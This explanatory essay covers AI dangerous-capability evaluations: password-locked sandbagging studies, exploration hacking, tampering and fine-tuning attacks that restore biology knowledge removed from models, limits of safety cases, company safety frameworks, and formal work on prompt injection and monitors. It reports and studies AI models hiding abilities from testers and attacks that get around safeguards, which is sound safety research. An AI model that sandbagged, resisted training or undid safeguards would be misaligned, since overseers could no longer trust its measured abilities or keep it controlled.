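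An evaluator who recognises good answers but can't write them can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the AI model's own successful attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), including steering, which adjusts an AI model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while working on an answer. According to a summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

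Le and colleagues then showed that how well steering recovers hidden abilities depends on the type of steering. Their version recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden multiple-choice performance in eleven AI models, matching fine-tuning. On three models that Hofstätter's team had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It also recovered programming ability from three models that specialise in code, but it was unreliable on a general one. Le and colleagues had built these locked models themselves. Their method needs a few examples of the AI model answering honestly, which they could get by using the password. It failed on models with another kind of lock, which disrupts the relevant activations every time the model runs.

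The researchers in these studies knew which AI models had a hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five AI models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless they received a password, and a second team had to find those two.

Prompting misled the second team, which tried many prompts, including Bible verses, and saw some honest models improve more than one of the underperforming models did. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task recovered all the hidden performance in both underperforming models, although for one of them the researchers confirmed this only after the game. Training on a different task didn't help when a model underperformed only on selected tasks. Even with fine-tuning, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because honest models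 sometimes improved too.

Artificial cases are better for showing that an elicitation method is weak than for showing that it is strong. If prompting misses an ability that researchers know a model has, a failed prompt is poor evidence that another model lacks an ability. But a method that recovers an ability hidden behind a password may not work on a model that underperforms for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock can be a simple rule, whereas an ability in a naturally trained model may depend on context in more complicated ways. Such a model may also never succeed by chance, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward.

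Some evidence suggests that the way researchers hide an ability affects how easily training can recover it. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that AI models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still not very much. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to elicit. However, their own models may have been unusually hard to catch because they had been trained to underperform directly. An AI model that reasons in writing about whether to underperform might reveal that it is doing so.

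### Tampering as a test

Tampering means changing an AI model's weights or activations to bring out behaviour that its developer tried to suppress. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied it as an evaluation method in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods meant to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving them 65 versions of the model. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model.

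The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Version of the AI model | No attack | Best input-only attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Removal method with the best overall rating | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Removal method with the second-best rating | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Removal method most resistant to tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% |

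An evaluator who tested the model only through its inputs would have concluded that the best-rated method had removed almost all of the capability, but someone with the weights could restore nearly the original score. The version most resistant to tampering often had difficulty writing fluent text, so its developer would have given up much of the model's usefulness to get that resistance.

Tampering tests are clearly useful when a developer plans to publish an AI model's weights. Che and colleagues also asked whether the tests could help with a model that outsiders reach only through prompts, where the danger is a prompt nobody has found yet. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input-only attack. The AI Security Institute then contributed a private input-only attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least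 as well on 60 versions.

A fine-tuning score can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of what better prompts might achieve. It isn't a guaranteed ceiling, since a single new attack produced five exceptions and all the versions came from one fairly small AI model. On the original model, which had no suppressed abilities, the best input-only attack did slightly better than the best tampering attack. Fine-tuning seems to provide a safety margin mainly when the model has an ability that something is blocking.

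### Claims with a stated fine-tuning budget

OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss simulated an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, and the further training improved the model much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and to training the model to use a web browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had never refused and rarely found anything useful online. Its score on the hardest set of hacking challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, none of the models they compared completed any of the simulated networks.

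OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field. Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why they may have underestimated the model's abilities. Their training data was fairly small and incomplete, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not repeat part of the pretraining to restore material that OpenAI had filtered out. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which an AI model learns from a large collection of text.

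That filtering had little visible effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced this way.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more strictly. They removed the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained several terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, then trained AI models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and about 305 million tokens, and report substantial resistance throughout. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

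O'Brien and colleagues' model was originally trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as were used to fine-tune it. The fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget at least 10,000 times as large. The studies also asked different questions. Wallace and colleagues asked how dangerous an AI model could become, while O'Brien and colleagues asked whether missing knowledge would return.

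The filtering result also depends on what the prompt contains. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after pretraining reduced this effect, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood both fine-tuning and the passage together.

Some claims of resistance to fine-tuning have failed when the test conditions changed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports short runs in which the advantage of O'Brien's filtered model disappeared or reversed. A budget of 10,000 steps therefore means little unless the claim also specifies the kind of training.

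Some researchers now measure resistance by the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover a lost ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) does this for abilities lost through filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. With both defences, a model with a billion weights needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model on medical text as it did with filtering alone. A multiple like this measures how much work the defence adds, and it doesn't imply that recovery is impossible.

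### Revealing an ability or teaching one

In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, one underperforming AI model gained 13 percentage points on a cybersecurity test when it received the password, but about 35 points after training on one demonstration. The password may not have released everything the model could do, or the training may have taught it something new. Training more clearly taught models something new in tic-tac-toe, where most of them, including honest ones, rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

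Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define an AI model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can produce in practice with a finite budget. They call training elicitation if it makes those behaviours more reliable, and creation if it adds new behaviours to the set.

A very large improvement can still be elicitation. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original AI model. In the ideal case, Li and Liu's equations imply that training changes the odds of one answer against another as follows:

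new odds = old odds × exp(d / β),

where d is the difference in reward between the two answers and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the original AI model gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise gives the same wrong one. If d / β is 10, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the model is then right about 69% of the time. Running the original model 10,000 times would have had a 63% chance of producing the right answer at least once, but a test with one attempt per question would almost certainly miss it, so training would seem to have created the ability. If the original probability had been one in a trillion, the same training would have raised it only to about one in 45 million.

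An evaluator can therefore test for elicitation by running the original model many more times and checking whether it occasionally succeeds. If a task requires a long series of unlikely steps, however, the model may never complete it through repetition alone. Search, tools or feedback on each step can enable the model to complete such a task, which Li and Liu consider closer to creating an ability than eliciting one. Fine-tuning on demonstrations may also create an ability, because demonstrations can supply information the model never had.

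The boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one depends on how much effort the evaluator allows, and Li and Liu don't offer a single way to measure it. The same training could count as creation for an evaluator who allows ten attempts with the original model and as elicitation for one who allows a million. A developer who relies on this distinction has to say how hard anyone tried to get the behaviour from the original model.

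A bounded capability claim also has to limit the training data and the amount of training. Fine-tuning can teach a model the task if there are enough worked examples, or let it memorize the answers if the data includes the test questions and answers. A claim that covered unlimited fine-tuning would fail for practically every AI model, just as no cipher meets the broadest definition of related-key security. A useful claim specifies how many examples the training may use, where they come from, whether they overlap with the test, and how long the training may last.

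The right limits on fine-tuning depend on who will have access to the weights. If users can only send prompts, the evaluator wants to know whether some undiscovered prompt could bring out the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that an AI model has an ability if a reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate as a professional would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. Fine-tuning for this purpose should use few examples, so that the model has little chance to learn the ability from them. Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, so most of the knowledge they recovered was probably already in the model.

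If the weights will be public, abilities that an attacker could teach the AI model also matter, and the limits should reflect a plausible attacker's resources, including expertise as well as money for computing. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have, so a novice with the same computing budget might not have been able to repeat their training.

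## Can an evaluation set an upper limit on what an AI model can do?

A developer who releases an AI model on the grounds that it lacks a dangerous skill needs to know the most that anyone will get it to do, but a test shows only what the testers got it to do. Some researchers think better testing can never establish that upper limit. Others think it can, for a particular use of the model and for a limited time.

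### The case against upper limits

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. If an AI model breaks into a test system, it can do at least that much. If it fails, the evaluators learn that their methods didn't work, but they have no principled way to tell whether those methods got the best out of the model. More training or a better scaffold could still turn the failure into a success, as Project Naptime's scaffold did for GPT-4 Turbo.

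An AI model can also pick up skills from the material it reads while working, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a dangerous task needs five skills and a model shows three of them in tests. It might acquire the other two during the task. Barnett and Thiergart add that even a model that narrowly fails all five tests, and so looks safe, might reach the required level this way.

Evaluators also have to think of the right tests. A language model trained partly on genetic data might notice biological dangers that human experts have missed, in which case nobody would have written a test for them.

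Taken literally, the argument would apply even to models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. Nobody has tried every possible scaffold on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, but people are confident that it won't break into a power station because it is so far below the level it would need. The argument is strongest when a model is close to a dangerous level, which is also when a developer most needs to know the model's upper limit.

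### Testers who stand in for attackers

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception for misuse, where evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of a model, which may be less than its full potential. If evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous skills and still fail, they have good reason to expect the attackers to fail too.

The opposing position is that a developer can use this exception to set a limit. The developer runs the evaluation with a team at least as capable as the people it worries about and takes the team's best result as the limit. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, and each would probably be more skilled. The developer then has to compare the labour and skill of two groups, which is easier than surveying every possible method.

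Let T be the best result the testers reach and A the best result the attackers will reach. The claim requires only that

A ≤ T.

T doesn't have to be the model's true maximum, because a method that neither group finds does no harm. The stand-in argument therefore avoids Barnett and Thiergart's first objection, but it raises a new question about how much better the testers have to be.

The arithmetic that Liu and colleagues used for repeated attempts gives a rough answer. Suppose both groups search independently and equally well, and the testers make n searches while the attackers make m. The attackers then find the better result with probability

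m / (n + m).

With equal effort, attackers beat the testers half the time, and the testers need 19 times the attackers' effort to bring this down to 5%. Real groups differ in skill and copy each other's methods, so these figures are only a guide, and attackers who beat the testers may do so by a trivial amount. Even so, requiring testers to be "at least as capable" as attackers is too weak a condition. The number m also includes everyone who might try during the period the claim covers, so a team that is more capable than any single attacker could still fall behind a thousand of them.

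Testers may have advantages that attackers can't obtain. The developer can give them a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and let them fine-tune it, while the public can only send prompts through a monitored service. In tampering experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as the best attack through prompts, which supports relying on this advantage.

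Barnett and Thiergart accepted that testers could meet the condition in principle, but thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 overlooked important threats or failed to bring out the models' full abilities. Governments are the hardest attackers for testers to imitate because they have large resources and their abilities are secret, so a developer can't easily find out whether its own team is better. As long as AI adds little to what human experts can do, a government may prefer to act directly instead of spending heavily on elicitation. That becomes less likely as AI models exceed human ability or make large-scale attacks cheap.

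### When methods improve or the weights become public

A limit found this way holds only while the AI model, the tools and the known techniques stay the same. Techniques improve, so the developer has to repeat the tests. This works reasonably well for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the testers can use it as soon as the attackers can. If the new results are worrying, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model.

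After the weights are public, testers can still discover that a model has become more dangerous, but nobody can recall the copies. Testers also lose their advantages over outsiders, because anyone can fine-tune the model or remove its refusals. In the formula above, m keeps growing after the day of release, but n does not. The developer would have to set a limit before release that allows for every method people will invent while the model is in use, and no team can do the work of the whole research community.

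OpenAI's gpt-oss study is therefore good evidence about what attackers with a seven-figure budget could do in August 2025. It is weaker evidence about attackers a year later, who could use another year of published methods. Those methods could make the study's claim false, but this would do less harm because a better model is usually available by then.

Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that determined governments could steal those of leading AI models. A capability claim that relies on testers having better access than attackers therefore also depends on how well the company protects the weights.

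### AI models that hide what they can do

Evaluations with stand-in testers can set an upper limit on what people will get out of an AI model, but not on what the model might do on its own with a skill it had hidden from the testers. A developer worried about such sandbagging needs a separate argument and can try one of two approaches.

One approach is to argue that sandbagging is unlikely. The developer checks whether the model can work out a strategy for underperforming, whether its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and whether it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. If a model sandbags on only a few important tasks, its scores look odd beside those on similar tasks. If it sandbags across a whole field, ordinary training in that field will tend to remove the sandbagging. The argument is weakest where nobody knows what score to expect. For example, it is hard to say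 how well a model should do at fooling a program that monitors its internal activity.

This approach is becoming harder to defend. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) considered the leading models of the time very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), states that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

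The second approach is to fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks and argue that the training would have removed any sandbagging. This works only if the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

Each of these conditions can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it. Training also recovers less capability when the demonstrations are poor, as happened with password-locked models. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model tries, so a model could resist it by avoiding the approaches that would work, which is known as exploration hacking. Human supervisors can counter this by suggesting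 an approach and checking that the model follows it, but only if they have thought of that approach themselves.

Barnett and Thiergart consider this decisive, because an AI model might discover a kind of security flaw that no human knows about, and "we can't train on examples we don't have." Reinforcement learning partly answers them, since a computer can often check whether an attack on a test system worked without anyone demonstrating the attack first. But this works only if the model really tries. The password experiments don't settle the matter either, because researchers can use them to confirm only that a method recovers an ability they already knew about. The case for an upper limit is therefore much weaker when a model acts on its own than when a human misuses it.

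### A safety case for limited hacking ability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the AI Security Institute, wrote a template for safety cases about AI-enabled cyber attacks. They used the simplest type of argument, an inability argument, which holds that an AI model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards.

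The template begins with an attacker, and its main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. This person has up to $1,000, several weeks and access to commercial AI models, and wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. The developer has to show that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience and the same budget. The scale of attackers goes up to a well-resourced government that spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation.

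Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern in others. This reasoning is sensible, but it can fail if an expert can use a partial answer that would be useless to a beginner.

Next the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe and measurable substitutes for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests skill at finding weaknesses, and another tests skill at exploiting them. To set the pass marks, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices would score using only internet search.

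Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, explain what a proxy task must satisfy. Success at the proxy has to be necessary for success at the real task:

If the model can do the dangerous task, it can pass the proxy test.

A developer can conclude from a failed proxy test that a model can't do the dangerous task only if the task requires the ability being tested. Goemans and colleagues suggest using experiments and expert opinion to show that a proxy is a strong indicator of real ability, but an indicator can be strong without being necessary. For instance, an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password may get into a system without finding any weakness in its software, so a model could fail a test of finding such weaknesses and still help that attacker.

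The developer then runs the tests and has to show that they brought out enough of the model's ability. The template names two ways they might not have, sandbagging and "prosaic underelicitation", in which the evaluators' effort falls short of what the attacker in the scenario could foreseeably manage. Under this definition, the same test can be adequate if the attacker is a beginner with $1,000 but inadequate if the attacker is a government.

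For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to use the best known prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Evaluators should continue until they see no more accidental failures and extra effort brings little improvement, and ideally until no known method would predictably bring a large gain. But diminishing returns from the methods a team has tried are weak evidence about what a method it hasn't thought of could achieve.

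The template also lists "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support the claim. People who discover better elicitation methods may keep them secret. A government may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws. The template suggests a more cautious pass mark to address both. Another defeater is a sudden jump in ability that would let a deceptive model resist fine-tuning. Developers might notice such a jump by tracking how abilities grow from one model to the next.

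Testing enough to rule out success on even the small budget in the main example is expensive. At AISI's price of about $10 for a long cybersecurity run, $1,000 pays for 100 attempts. Showing that all 100 would very probably fail takes about 5,800 straight failures, which would cost about $58,000 for one task with one scaffold.

Since 2024, AI models have also become too capable for the example to hold. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's hardest simulated network for well under the non-expert's $1,000. A developer could hardly make an inability argument for such a model and would have to argue instead that its safeguards work.

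Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as true or false, and they suggest later versions use probabilities. If a safety case needs five independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

### Stating the assumptions openly

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that the law require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They list ten such assumptions. Three are about existing AI models: that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that elicitation was adequate. The other seven are predictions about future models, for example, that warning signs will appear before dangerous abilities do.

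Independent experts would review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that might give attackers ideas. Development would have to stop if the justifications were inadequate or the tests revealed an unacceptable danger.

The first part of the proposal would take little effort and help readers see which attackers a claim covers. The second part is much harder to meet. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, and that for high-risk systems the assumptions should hold with very high probability. A regulator who applied both statements strictly would probably have to halt much of the work on advanced AI. Readers who don't want that outcome can still support the disclosure rule, since a claim with stated assumptions is easier to check whatever the penalty.

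### Stronger tests

Better elicitation widens the class of methods a capability claim covers. Developers already promise some of this in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google says it seeks to use scaffolds, test-time compute and other aids suited to each threat, so that it tests the systems people are likely to build with the model as well as the model alone. The framework does not specify how much of these aids Google will use.

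Google also admits that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators do, so it says its evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to speed up AI research with its models. In that area, it may also use its own progress as evidence. This is a stand-in argument in which the company's whole research staff act as the testers, and it is more convincing than most because those researchers have a strong incentive to succeed.

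Anthropic has moved away from detailed rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a substantial rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026. In the July version, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong case for safety instead. The policy's four main sections set no standard for elicitation, but they do describe the people a threshold concerns. One threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, and another concerns a well-resourced team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

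Anthropic has adopted a form of the stand-in test for its safeguards. It plans to improve its internal testers until they find more ways around those safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The company can measure this comparison, though it concerns safeguards rather than capability. Developers could set a similar goal for elicitation by inviting outsiders to beat their test scores.

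*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 on 65 criteria. Three of the criteria concern how well a company's capability tests would stand up to better methods.

| Criterion | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| A stated frequency of testing | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
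| Allowance for later gains from fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar methods | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |

No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders review its test methods. The scores measure whether a company's document includes a commitment, so the company may do better or worse in practice. Anthropic's scores are also out of date because it has since rewritten the policy they apply to. The earlier policy tied new tests to fixed periods and to increases in training compute.

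OpenAI earned its high score for expertly describing several elicitation strategies. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and on the same day published a second framework that explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

Those laws give companies a reason to be vague. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" elicitation than a promise of 50 million tokens per task.

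### Access for outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice uses the same word when it calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to an AI model, information about it and time to test it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that appropriate access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods, and that the Code doesn't specify what these mean. They propose three levels of access, which they believe correspond to the three standards.

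| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information about the model | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune on chosen data and see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token | Substantial | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also see and change all internal values, and control how fine-tuning works | Comprehensive | More innovative |

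At AL1, an evaluator can support a claim about prompts, tools and scaffolds but can't test fine-tuning. Evaluators at this level may also have a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which lets them tell refusal from inability.

Token probabilities help an evaluator find abilities that rarely appear in a model's output. Suppose the correct answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of one half. The model will write the whole answer about once in a million attempts. An evaluator at AL1 would almost certainly never see it, but an evaluator at AL2 could calculate its probability without running the model a million times. This calculation works only if the evaluator already knows the answer and the model writes it without reasoning first.

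Charnock and colleagues report that, under the Code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can use existing tests and basic prompts, but they usually can't build a scaffold for the task or repeat tests that went wrong. Longer access can delay a release, though, and the model may change during testing.

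Giving evaluators more access also creates security risks, since a leak could reveal ways around a model's safeguards or help someone copy its design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator can see.

### Margins

A margin doesn't widen the tests. It allows for the possibility that they missed something. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level of capability, so that a warning comes before a model reaches that level. The margin has to cover two things: progress before the next assessment, and the elicitation gap. If D is the dangerous level, g is the factor by which capability grows between assessments and e is the factor by which better elicitation could raise the score, the alert level should be no higher than

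D / (g × e).

AISI's time horizons for cybersecurity show how large this margin might have to be. The horizons double every 4.7 months, so they grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. Raising the token limit increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14, a further factor of 7. Together these give a factor of about 17. If a model that could do 34-hour tasks were dangerous, a developer that tested every six months with the lower token limit should raise the alarm at 2 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, and other skills may grow at different rates, but a margin of 10 or 20% would clearly be too small.

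The formula also assumes that capability grows steadily. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on this. The dangerous skill may follow the warning sign in less time than passes between tests, or both may appear at once because the same improvement causes them. A new elicitation method could also suddenly bring out both in an existing model.

Google's margin also depends on judgement. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may raise the threshold if it concludes that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far away. Raising it makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but a company under commercial pressure could also use up its margin this way.

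### Testing again

Retesting can show that an earlier claim has become false, though it can't make the claim true. How useful this is depends on how soon the developer retests and what it can still do in response.

Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version is significantly more capable and the change could undermine the case for accepting the risk. These rules don't require a new assessment when outsiders invent a better scaffold for an unchanged model, although Google also considers outside evaluations and what it learns from monitoring its released models.

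Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The reports must include evaluation results for each model, but the rules don't require Anthropic to repeat old tests with newer methods. Microsoft's commitment is more specific. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Microsoft promises to re-evaluate models at least every six months to measure gains from fine-tuning and tools.

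Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or below for monitoring factors outside their own models, such as attackers' abilities and the falling cost of elicitation. Changes in these factors can make a capability claim false even if the model stays the same.

The template by Goemans and colleagues relies on monitoring for new types of attack, which developers can't test for in advance. It would require plans for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm may happen faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product that earns money.

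A developer can also stop claiming an upper limit. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Such a statement requires only results high enough to cause concern, whereas a claim that a model is below a dangerous level requires an upper limit. A developer that restricts a model whenever it can't rule out danger will sometimes restrict a harmless one, and once it stops arguing that the model is incapable of serious harm, safety depends entirely on whether its safeguards work.

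## Where does the comparison with cryptography hold, and where does it fail?

Researchers have begun to write definitions for AI systems modeled on cryptography's security games. These definitions cover attacks on products built with AI, such as an assistant that reads its user's email, but do not address what an AI model can do. They still help to show how much of cryptography's method carries over, because anyone writing one must decide what replaces the challenger, the adversary and the hard problem.

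### A security game for AI systems

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system as two procedures. One trains a model on data, and the other takes a prompt and context and returns a result. A rule, φ, defines which results are acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. The system is "p-complete" if its results are acceptable with probability at least p when nobody attacks it.

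In the security game, an adversary tries to obtain an unacceptable result. A list of permissions states whether the adversary may inspect the trained model, query it, add to its training data or add to the context it reads. A further rule, ψ, discounts trivial wins. For example, an adversary who trains the model to believe that elephants can fly gets no credit when it repeats this. Because the system may fail with probability 1 − p even without an attack, only the excess counts:

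advantage = Pr[the adversary obtains an unacceptable result] − (1 − p).

The system is secure if no efficient adversary with those permissions has an advantage above ε.

Villa and colleagues prove that one strict form of privacy conflicts with usefulness. Suppose a system learns to tell cats from dogs using n labelled pictures, and nobody who sees the trained model can tell, with an advantage above ε, whether any one picture had the right label. Now swap the labels one at a time. Each swap barely changes the system's behaviour, but after n swaps it should call every cat a dog. If the training method treats the two labels alike, the system can therefore be right with probability at most

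1/2 + nε.

With a million pictures and an ε of one in a billion, that is 50.1%, hardly better than a coin toss. Villa and colleagues consider protecting every picture this strictly excessive.

They also prove that a system can combine a model that proposes results with a filter that rejects bad ones. If the two parts are acceptable with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the whole is acceptable with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Parts that work 99% and 98% of the time make a system that works at least 97% of the time, but two parts that each work 60% of the time guarantee only 20%. A similar sum holds for security.

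The paper proves that the combined system is secure if its parts are, but not that any real part is secure. Counter mode has a similar theorem, but it assumes the security of a block function that cryptanalysts have studied for years. Villa and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can write φ as a program, so nobody could score their game automatically. In the find-then-guess game, by contrast, the challenger can score every guess because it knows which message it encrypted.

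### Security relative to a reference agent

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) studies a narrower problem and proves more about it. An AI agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden there, a problem called prompt injection. A ban on revealing any private information would rule out many useful assistants, so Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same task and controls but never obeys text from strangers. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also have leaked.

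Suppose a user lets the agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If a stranger's hidden instruction makes the agent send the calendar, the agent still meets the definition, because the stranger could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the agent also sends a password reset code, it fails the definition, because the reference agent would never send one.

The main theorem concerns a monitor, a program that allows or denies each of the agent's actions. If the monitor withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its task. Dongol also proved or refuted security for 25 small example agents. The proofs and definitions run to about 31,600 lines. Claude Code helped write the proofs, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified them. This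 verification largely removes the risk of a gap like the one in the OAEP proof, but Isabelle can't check whether the definition matches a real product.

Dongol assumes very little about the AI model. The attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys, so the theorem also covers models not yet built. The theorem requires each hidden instruction to trigger a single action, and it excludes models whose obedience depends on a secret or on the monitor's response. The work also leaves out side channels and attacks that make the agent do harm without leaking anything. Seven further assumptions concern the software around the model. One is that the model can reach its tools only through the monitor.

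One of the examples resembles Kocher's timing attacks. If the user approves the exact wording of every reply, the agent is secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of its messages, but not against one who also sees when it sends them.

### From security to capability

Neither paper makes a claim about capability, so extending them to capability claims is an inference. Villa and colleagues' game can express a bounded capability claim if φ rejects any result that completes a dangerous task T. Security then means that no efficient adversary can get the AI model to complete T with probability above τ.

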